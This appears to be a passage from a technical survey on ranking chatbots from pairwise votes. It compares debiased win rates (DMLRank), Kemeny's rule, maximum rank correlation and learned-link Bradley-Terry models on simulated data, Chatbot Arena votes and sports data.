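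### DMLRank on simulated and real votes

Frauen and colleagues tested the correction on simulated votes among three models, with ties, in 100 runs. The table shows the results for 3,000 prompts, with intervals meant to have 95% coverage.

| Score | Error, plug-in | Error, corrected | Coverage, plug-in | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 0.10 | 0.05 | 15% | 97% |
| Bradley-Terry (least squares) | 0.22 | 0.08 | 5% | 90% |
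| Rank Centrality (modified) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 5% | 95% |

The correction at least halved the error and fixed most of the coverage shortfall, though coverage for the Bradley-Terry version was still somewhat low, at 85% with 2,000 prompts. The test was easier than a real leaderboard because each ordered pair of models had a vote on roughly 30% of prompts, so dividing by π multiplied residuals by only about three. With 20 models and one vote per prompt, the factor is around 380, which makes the correction much noisier.

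These experiments leave out a simpler method. An operator who knows the sampling probabilities can estimate the average win rate without a classifier, by averaging the observed win rates of the pairs. A classifier can only reduce the noise in this estimate, by accounting for differences in votes between prompts. If a model wins 50% of votes on half the prompts and 80% on the others, even a perfect classifier would remove only about a tenth of the variance and narrow the intervals by about 5%.

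In a test with cyclic preferences, the corrected least-squares score had a lower error than a version that assumed the Bradley-Terry formula, but it had a higher error when the formula was true. Better judges also lowered the error, but the test simulated them by adding noise to the true win probabilities, so it does not show how much a real language-model judge would help.

DMLRank also produces a rule for choosing pairs, which samples a pair more often if its votes are noisy and its win rate has a large effect on the scores. Compared with random sampling, the rule reduced mean squared error by 8% for the average win rate, 4% for Bradley-Terry and 15% for Rank Centrality, but the uncertainty ranges over the 50 runs overlapped in all three cases. For the average win rate, and before any limits on the sampling probabilities, the rule samples a pair with a 99% win rate about a fifth as often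 as an evenly matched pair, but for the least-squares Bradley-Terry score, it samples the 99% pair five times as often if both pairs cost the same to sample.

On real data, Frauen and colleagues used 32,980 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models, about 174 per pair. The features were a text summary of each prompt, a toxicity estimate and the turn number. All three scores gave rankings that largely agreed with the leaderboard order the platform's founders published in 2023, though the Bradley-Terry version differed from it most. The plug-in intervals shrank almost to nothing, as theory predicts. Results were similar with a different text summary and with 2,396 human judgments from MT-bench. Nobody knows the true order of the models in these datasets, so these results cannot show which ranking is best.

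### Objections to dropping the curve

**The scores depend on which models are listed.** Without D, B's average win rate in the win matrix above falls from 58% to 37.5%, and B goes from first place to last. A maximum-likelihood fit with equal sampling has the same problem. Rank Centrality and the Copeland score keep A, B and C in the same order here, though neither always does. An operator could keep the average stable by always computing it against a fixed panel of opponents, but someone would have to choose the panel, and every new model would need votes against each member.

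**Win rates need votes on every pair.** Fang and colleagues note that counting methods don't use indirect comparisons through chains of shared opponents. Reweighting corrects for uneven sampling, but Frauen and colleagues warn that estimates become unstable when a pair's chance of a vote is very small. They suggest limiting the weights, which makes the estimates steadier but adds some bias. If a retired model and a newer one were never compared, the operator has to assume either a formula for the votes or that a classifier can generalise from other pairs. In practice, the operator chooses between collecting more votes and making stronger assumptions.

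The three rankings of A, B and C would still disagree with more votes, because their win matrix was exact. A developer who wants the model that most voters prefer to any given rival should choose A, and one who cares about the share of all battles won should choose B. C suits someone who thinks that beating strong rivals should count for more. Statistical methods can estimate each score well and measure the uncertainty in its ranking, but choosing between the scores is a value judgement.

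GARS makes it easy to add other scores. Frauen and colleagues suggest scoring each model by its worst match-up, which would rank A first because its win rate never falls below 55%. They also suggest counting only clear wins. With a threshold of 60%, B and C would have one each and A none. The scores also depend on how ties are counted. For votes with the four outcomes win, loss, both good and both bad, their default gives each model full credit when the voter likes both answers and none when the voter likes neither. If voters always liked both models' answers, each model would score 100%, compared with 50% under Arena's half-win rule.

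## Ranking with rank correlation or with a curve learned from the votes

Average win rates don't assume a curve, but they need votes on every pair. Two other approaches also drop the logistic curve, and they can work when some pairs have no votes. Rank-correlation methods look for the order of models, or of score gaps, that agrees best with the order of the outcomes. Learned-link methods estimate the curve and the scores together from the votes.

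### The order that contradicts the fewest votes

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. For every pair of items, check whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. Then

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C put four of the six pairs in the same order and two pairs (A and B, C and D) in opposite order, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. The number of pairs in opposite order, here 2, is the Kendall distance.

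A vote between two models ranks two items. Its distance from a leaderboard's order is 0 if the higher-ranked model won and 1 if it lost, so the total distance over all votes is the number of votes that the leaderboard contradicts. Kemeny's rule, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, picks the order with the smallest total. In Xing's three-model example, A beats each of B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. With 100 votes on each pair, the order A, B, C contradicts 40 + 40 + 12 = 92 votes, while B, A, C contradicts 112. Kemeny's rule puts A first, while the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first.

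Lanctot and colleagues explain that the rule also gives a maximum-likelihood estimate under an account of voting that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. This account assumes that every vote goes to the better model with the same probability *p* > 1/2, however far apart the two models are. If an order agrees with *a* votes and contradicts *c*, the probability of the votes is *p*^*a* (1 − *p*)^*c*, which is highest for the order that contradicts the fewest votes.

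Kemeny's rule can find the right order even if Condorcet's account is false. Under weak stochastic transitivity, the model ranked higher in the true order has the majority in every pair. With enough votes on every pair, the true order therefore contradicts fewer votes than any other, however unevenly the operator samples the pairs. Econometricians call the same idea maximum score, which Charles Manski introduced in 1975 for yes-or-no outcomes. It chooses the coefficients that give the most correct predictions, regardless of how confident each prediction was.

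How often each pair is compared affects Kemeny's ranking only when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. With equal votes on each pair, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB fit the votes equally well. If voters see C against A half as often as the other pairs, ABC fits best, because it contradicts the majority only in that pair. The treatment of ties shifts Bradley-Terry scores but doesn't affect Kemeny's ranking, because a tie contradicts neither order.

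### What the curve is worth when it is true

Ranking by the count of contradicted votes uses less information than a Bradley-Terry fit, so it should need more votes when the formula is true. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) tested this in simulations with about two votes per pair, searching for the order that contradicts the fewest votes. The table gives the average share of pairs in the wrong order when ranking 100 items.

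| How the votes arise | Bradley-Terry fit | Average win rate | Fewest contradicted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better item wins 55% to 95% of the time, at random for each vote | 6.4% | 8.9% | 2.3% |
| The better item wins about 80% within each half of the list and 70% across halves | 8.7% | 12.5% | 1.7% |
| The Bradley-Terry formula is true | 3.8% | 7.1% | 6.5% |

When the Bradley-Terry formula is true, counting contradictions produces about 70% more errors than the Bradley-Terry fit, and the ratio is about the same with 500 items. Zhang and Chen call the method only slightly inferior, but an operator who trusts the formula would need a good reason to accept the extra errors.

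The first row favours their method more than it seems to. The random win rates average 75% for every pair, as in Condorcet's account, so counting contradictions is the maximum-likelihood method there. These averages also satisfy strong transitivity, so the Bradley-Terry fit would reach the right order with enough votes, and its errors in that row come from noise.

The second row violates strong transitivity. The best item in the lower half has a higher average win rate than the worst item in the upper half, although it usually loses to that item. Even with equal sampling and unlimited votes, rankings by average win rate and by the Bradley-Terry fit would both have about 2.8% of pairs in the wrong order. But this would require comparisons within an entire half of the list to be unusually decisive, a much larger departure than Bakshi and colleagues found between related models on Arena.

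Zhang and Chen also ranked 875 professional tennis players from their matches between 2000 and 2018. The Bradley-Terry ranking and the ranking that contradicts the fewest matches had a tau of only 0.47, so they disagreed on about 26% of pairs. Bradley-Terry placed Roger Federer above Rafael Nadal, while the other ranking reversed them, consistent with Nadal's 24 wins in their 40 career meetings. Part of the disagreement is arbitrary because only 7% of the pairs had ever met. Two neighbours in the ranking who never played each other can swap places without contradicting any more matches, so many rankings tie for the fewest contradictions, and the search returns one of them.

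The gain was small in a sparser test, where Lanctot and colleagues ranked 52,958 players of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, and checked the rankings on held-out games. Elo misordered 8.34 of the 21 pairs of players in a typical game. The ranking from their capped penalty, a smooth version of the contradiction count, misordered 8.10, and the one from their bowl-shaped penalty misordered 8.05.

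### Maximum rank correlation

Kemeny's rule uses a win rate only to find which model has the majority, and ignores the size of that majority. If the same increasing curve converts score gaps to win rates for every pair, a pair with an 80% win rate must have a larger score gap than one with a 60% win rate, whatever the curve's shape. Aaron Han's maximum rank correlation estimator, from 1987, uses this information by comparing votes with each other.

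Each vote keeps its row from the logistic regression, with +1 for the left-hand model and −1 for the right-hand one. Multiplying this row by the scores gives the vote's score gap, d = s(left) − s(right). Now take one vote that the left-hand model won and one that it lost. The scores agree with this pair of votes if the gap was larger in the vote it won. Han's estimator chooses the scores that agree with as many such pairs as possible:

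(1 / (N₁N₀)) Σ [ 1(d_i > d_j) + ½ · 1(d_i = d_j) ]

where i runs over the N₁ wins, j runs over the N₀ losses, and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For win/loss data, this is the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well a number separates two groups. It is 0.5 for scores that carry no information and 1 for scores that separate wins from losses perfectly.

If the side of the screen has no effect on votes, each vote can count twice, as a win for one side and a loss for the other. Let g be the winner's score minus the loser's. The objective becomes the share of vote pairs for which g_i + g_j > 0, with half credit when the sum is zero. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, recommends this version because it uses the data twice. The first version, which compares wins with losses, is better suited to a site where voters favour the left-hand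 answer. If the left-hand advantage is constant, it only shifts the curve, which still increases, so the comparison is unaffected.

With many votes per pair, the winner-coded objective is highest when the pairs of models with the largest score gaps also have the most lopsided votes. For one vote from each of two pairs with different gaps, the sum g_i + g_j is positive if the favourite won in the pair with the larger gap and negative if it lost, whatever happened in the other vote. The two pairs together therefore contribute the favourite's win rate in the pair with the larger gap.

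No shared curve fits the four-model table, so no scores can put all six gaps in the order of the win rates. With equal votes on every pair, the best compromise gets one comparison wrong by placing A and C further apart than B and D, although A beats C 70% of the time and B beats D 80% of the time. This compromise requires the gap from A to B to be larger than the gap from B to C, the gap from B to C to be larger than the gap from C to D, and the last two gaps to add up to more than the first. Gaps of 100, 80 and 60 points meet these conditions, and so do gaps of 100, 99 and 98. The order of the models is the same in every case, but A's lead over D can be anything between two and three times its lead over B.

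### Why a leaderboard does not pin down the scores

Robert Sherman proved in 1993 that, under suitable conditions, the error of Han's estimator follows a normal distribution and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. One condition is that a predictor varies continuously. *Semi-parametric Order-based Generalized Multivariate Regression* (Kharratzadeh and Coates, 2016) states a similar condition for its own rank-correlation method, requiring a predictor that can take any value whatever the values of the others. Averaging over continuous values turns a sum of steps into a smooth function, and the curvature at its maximum determines the standard errors.

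A leaderboard has no continuous predictor. With 100 models there are 4,950 pairs, so the score gap in a vote can take only 4,950 values and their negatives. The objective is therefore a step function even with unlimited votes. A small change in a score has no effect unless it changes the order of two gaps, so a whole region of scores ties for the maximum. *Exact Computation of Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* (Shin and Todorov, 2021) describes the estimator as "point robust" because that region still contains the true scores when the conditions for a unique answer fail.

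The region shrinks as the pool grows, since every new model adds gaps to compare. Kallus proves that, in the limit where the gaps fill a whole range and any two of them that add up to a third can occur together, the order of the gaps fixes the scores up to a common scale factor. A long leaderboard with votes on most pairs may come close to this limit, though a sparse one may not.

In the example with normal-curve voters, three 80% steps lead from B up to C and one 98.5% step leads from B up to A. Under a shared increasing curve, A's gap over B is larger than each of the 80% gaps, but because the schedule is sparse, the votes do not determine whether it is larger than all three added together. If it is, A ranks first, and if it is not, A ranks second or third. The logistic fit ranks A first, but without assuming a specific curve, A's rank is undetermined, and more votes on the same four pairs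 would not settle it.

The next table applies three methods to this and two other constructed examples, with unlimited votes and equal votes on every pair that meets.

| Example | Bradley-Terry fit | Fewest contradicted votes | Maximum rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-curve voters, four pairs | A, C, E, D, B | A anywhere from 1st to 4th | A anywhere from 1st to 3rd |
| The same, plus A against C | C, A, E, D, B | C first, A from 2nd to 4th | C, A, E, D, B |
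| Tang and colleagues' five models, four pairs | 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | Model 3 from 1st to 4th | Model 3 from 1st to 3rd |
| The same, plus 2 against 3 | 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 2, then 3 and 4 in either order, then 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Xing's three models, all pairs | B, A, C | A, B, C | B, A, C |

In the second and fourth rows, maximum rank correlation recovers the whole true order from five pairs. It makes better use of the added votes than Kemeny's rule because a narrow majority indicates that the gap between two models is small, as well as which one is better. In the fourth row it succeeds even though no shared curve fits the votes.

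The last row shows the drawback of using margins. B's 88% win rate against C requires the largest gap, but placing A above B would make the gap between A and C even larger. Placing B first agrees with 73% of vote pairs, compared with 69% for placing A first, so maximum rank correlation, like the Bradley-Terry fit, ranks B above A, the majority winner. It doesn't assume that the curve is logistic, but it still assumes that all pairs share one curve, so unequal decisiveness can still distort its ranking.

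### Finding the best order

There are about 10^158 ways to order 100 models. If the observed majorities contain no cycle, finding Kemeny's order is easy, because any order that respects them all is optimal. Cycles make it hard, and sampling noise can easily produce them among closely matched models. *Consensus ranking by quantum annealing* (2025) notes that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard and that even verifying one is coNP-complete, so no known method does either quickly for every long list.

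Zhang and Chen approximate the count by replacing each step with a steep S-shaped curve, which they make steeper in stages, and then sort the resulting scores. They then try every rearrangement of three neighbours until none helps. Their theory requires only an order that contradicts no more votes than the true one does, and the search met this standard in more than 95% of their simulations. Lanctot and colleagues' smooth version also stays close to the exact answer. On 865 sets of rankings with at most ten options, its average Kendall distance from the Kemeny order was at most 4.3% of the maximum in every size group.

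Maximum rank correlation is harder still because its objective has no slope to follow and many local peaks, so a search can stop at the wrong one. Shin and Todorov compute the exact maximum by representing each comparison with a variable that must be 0 or 1, matching the sign of the corresponding difference. A solver fixes these variables one at a time, creating a branch for each value, and lets the rest take fractional values to get an upper limit on the objective in each branch. It discards any branch whose limit is no better than the best answer so far. In their example with three variables and eight combinations, one branch reaches 24/144 and the limit for the other is 23/144, so the solver finishes after two calculations. If it runs out of time, it still reports how far the best answer could be from the true maximum.

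A leaderboard operator can combine all votes on a pair into one win rate, so the size of the problem depends on the number of models. Ten models have 45 pairs and 990 comparisons between their gaps. With 100 models, the number of comparisons exceeds 12 million, and an exact search would take far more computation.

Replacing the steps with a smooth penalty makes the search easier, but it can make the ranking depend on an assumed curve again. Kallus suggests the penalty log(1 + e^(−(g_i + g_j))), which uses the logistic function. In his simulations, this version gave some protection when the true curve was close to the logistic one, but it got worse as the true curve moved further away.

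### Precision and the bootstrap

Even when Sherman's conditions hold, Kallus notes, Han's estimator generally has a larger variance than the lower limit that Stephen Cosslett derived for estimators that do not know the curve. Another method reaches that limit. *On Rank Estimators in Increasing Dimensions* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2019) proves that the error of Han's estimator still shrinks at the usual rate when the number of coefficients, here the scores, grows with the data. But the normal approximation, on which confidence intervals rely, needs far more data, and in the paper's simulations it got worse quickly as the number of coefficients increased.

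The ordinary bootstrap does not work for maximum score. With continuous predictors, the estimator's error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of observations, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2017), in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Consistent Estimators*, explain that the spread of the estimates from ordinary resamples does not approach the true spread, even as the dataset grows. They make the bootstrap work by changing the shape of the objective in the resamples. Patra, Seijo and Sen (2011), in *A consistent bootstrap procedure for the maximum score estimator*, resample from a smoothed estimate of the process that generates the outcomes. In their simulations, this did better than drawing resamples smaller than the dataset, a common remedy when the bootstrap fails.

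Maximum rank correlation is better behaved, because Sherman's theorem shows that its estimates are approximately normal in large samples. Normality alone does not guarantee that the bootstrap is valid. *On the failure of the bootstrap for Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2023) proves that the ordinary bootstrap misestimates the variance of Chatterjee's rank correlation, a different statistic, even though it is also approximately normal in large samples.

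These results concern continuous predictors, so none of them transfers directly to a leaderboard. If every pair has met and no pair is exactly even, the observed majorities all match the true ones once there are enough votes. Kemeny's order then stops changing, and so do its resamples. Even then, several orders can tie for best. In the normal-curve example, the order with A first and the order with C first tie in the full dataset and in nearly every resample. A search that starts from Bradley-Terry scores would return A first each time, so the bootstrap would show no variation. A link-free ranking should therefore come with the range of positions each model can take among the best orders, as in the table above, in addition to any measure of sampling noise.

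### Learning the curve

Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, keeps one score per player and estimates the link. The method starts with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, sorts the pairs by their fitted score gaps, and finds the non-decreasing curve that best matches the observed win rates. If the rates, in order of gap, are 60%, 56% and 70%, the first two are out of order, so the algorithm replaces both with their average of 58%. It repeats this until no neighbours are out of order, then joins the results with straight lines. The method then alternates between adjusting the scores with the curve fixed and estimating the curve again.

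Each round can only reduce the error on the votes used for fitting. But once the curve is not logistic, the penalty is no longer convex, so the scores may settle at a local minimum. Too many rounds fit noise, so Yamasaki chooses the number by cross-validation, testing on held-out parts of the data. For a leaderboard, it matters that the method gives equal weight to every pair that has met, however few votes the pair has, and that its curve can have flat stretches. Because of the flat stretches, two players with different scores can have a predicted win rate of exactly 50% against each other, so Yamasaki ranks players by their average predicted win rate, which allows ties.

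Yamasaki tested the method on simulated players whose win rates followed a Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly than the logistic one. In many cases, the method improved predictions for pairs that had not met. Yamasaki attributes the gain with few matches to less overfitting, not to a better curve. With many players or many matches, the learned curve corrected the error from assuming a logistic one. The sports results were similar. For 20 English football teams and 30 American baseball teams, the method improved predictions only when it had a small share of the pairs to learn from. For 457 tennis players it helped more widely, possibly because the logistic curve fitted their results less well.

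Rankings improved in most of the tests, as measured by Kendall's tau. The best version usually updated the curve once and kept the original scores. Because the curve never decreases, that version can tie two players but cannot reverse their order. It improved the rankings only by tying pairs that the Bradley-Terry fit was likely to get wrong. An operator can do much the same with rank sets.

Sparse votes can leave the ranking undetermined even when the curve is learned from them. In the normal-curve example, the logistic fit leaves no error to reduce, so the procedure stops there and ranks A first. If it started from the normal curve, it would rank C first.

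Yu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum pairwise-rank-likelihood-based inference for the semiparametric transformation model*, fit an increasing curve to ordinary numerical outcomes in the same way, by comparing every pair of observations. They could prove only the cube-root convergence rate for the coefficients. A modified version of the estimator, which solves a simpler set of equations, reaches the usual square-root rate. Both results again need continuous predictors.

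Kallus applies learned links to training language models on human preferences. The most common shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization, assumes the logistic curve. One of Kallus's alternatives replaces that curve with an estimate, made for each candidate set of scores, of how the share of wins changes with the score gap. Near the true scores, a small error in the estimated curve changes the result only by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the error. In simulations with 1,000 preferences each, this alternative did best at every degree of departure from the logistic curve, while Direct Preference Optimization got steadily worse as the departure grew.

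A second experiment used a small version of the language model Qwen3, with 5,000 prompts and simulated votes based on a reward model's scores. The results were similar but noisier, with only four repetitions. The version based on rank correlation was the most stable alternative. Both experiments used a single shared curve by design, so they do not test what happens when decisiveness varies from pair to pair.

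### Applications to chatbot votes

Nobody appears to have published a ranking of chatbots from human votes that uses maximum rank correlation or a learned monotone link. Yamasaki mentions Chatbot Arena only as an example of paired comparisons. In the closest test, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied several related voting rules, which follow majority preferences when these are consistent, to 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations with 20 models. The rankings mostly agreed with Elo's, but one rule found a cycle among three of the weaker models. With an average of about 174 votes per pair, an observed win rate has a standard error of almost four percentage points, so noise alone could produce a cycle among close models.

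*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) applied Kemeny's rule to language models' judgements of one another's answers. Of the methods it compared for combining these judgements, Kemeny's rule produced the ranking closest to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. That leaderboard was itself built from fitted scores, so the result does not show that Kemeny's rule would rank models from Arena's own votes better than fitted scores do.

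A learned curve would probably change the order on Arena very little. When every pair has equal weight, a wrong shared curve does not affect the Bradley-Terry order. The misfit that Bakshi and colleagues found differs from pair to pair, so no single curve can remove it. A learned curve would be most useful for forecasting lopsided contests and contests between models that have never met. Kemeny's rule can handle unequal decisiveness, but it gives no forecasts and needs a clear majority in each close pair.

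The difference in answer length, which LMSYS has already added to its fit, could serve as the continuous predictor that Sherman's result requires, since length varies almost continuously. If longer answers raise a model's chance of winning, an analyst could measure the score gap between two models in words, by finding how much longer the weaker model's answers must be for votes to split evenly. In the normal-curve example, this measurement would show whether three 80% steps add up to more than one 98.5% step. The analyst would not have to assume a curve, but would have to assume that each extra word changes the score gap by the same amount for every pair of models.
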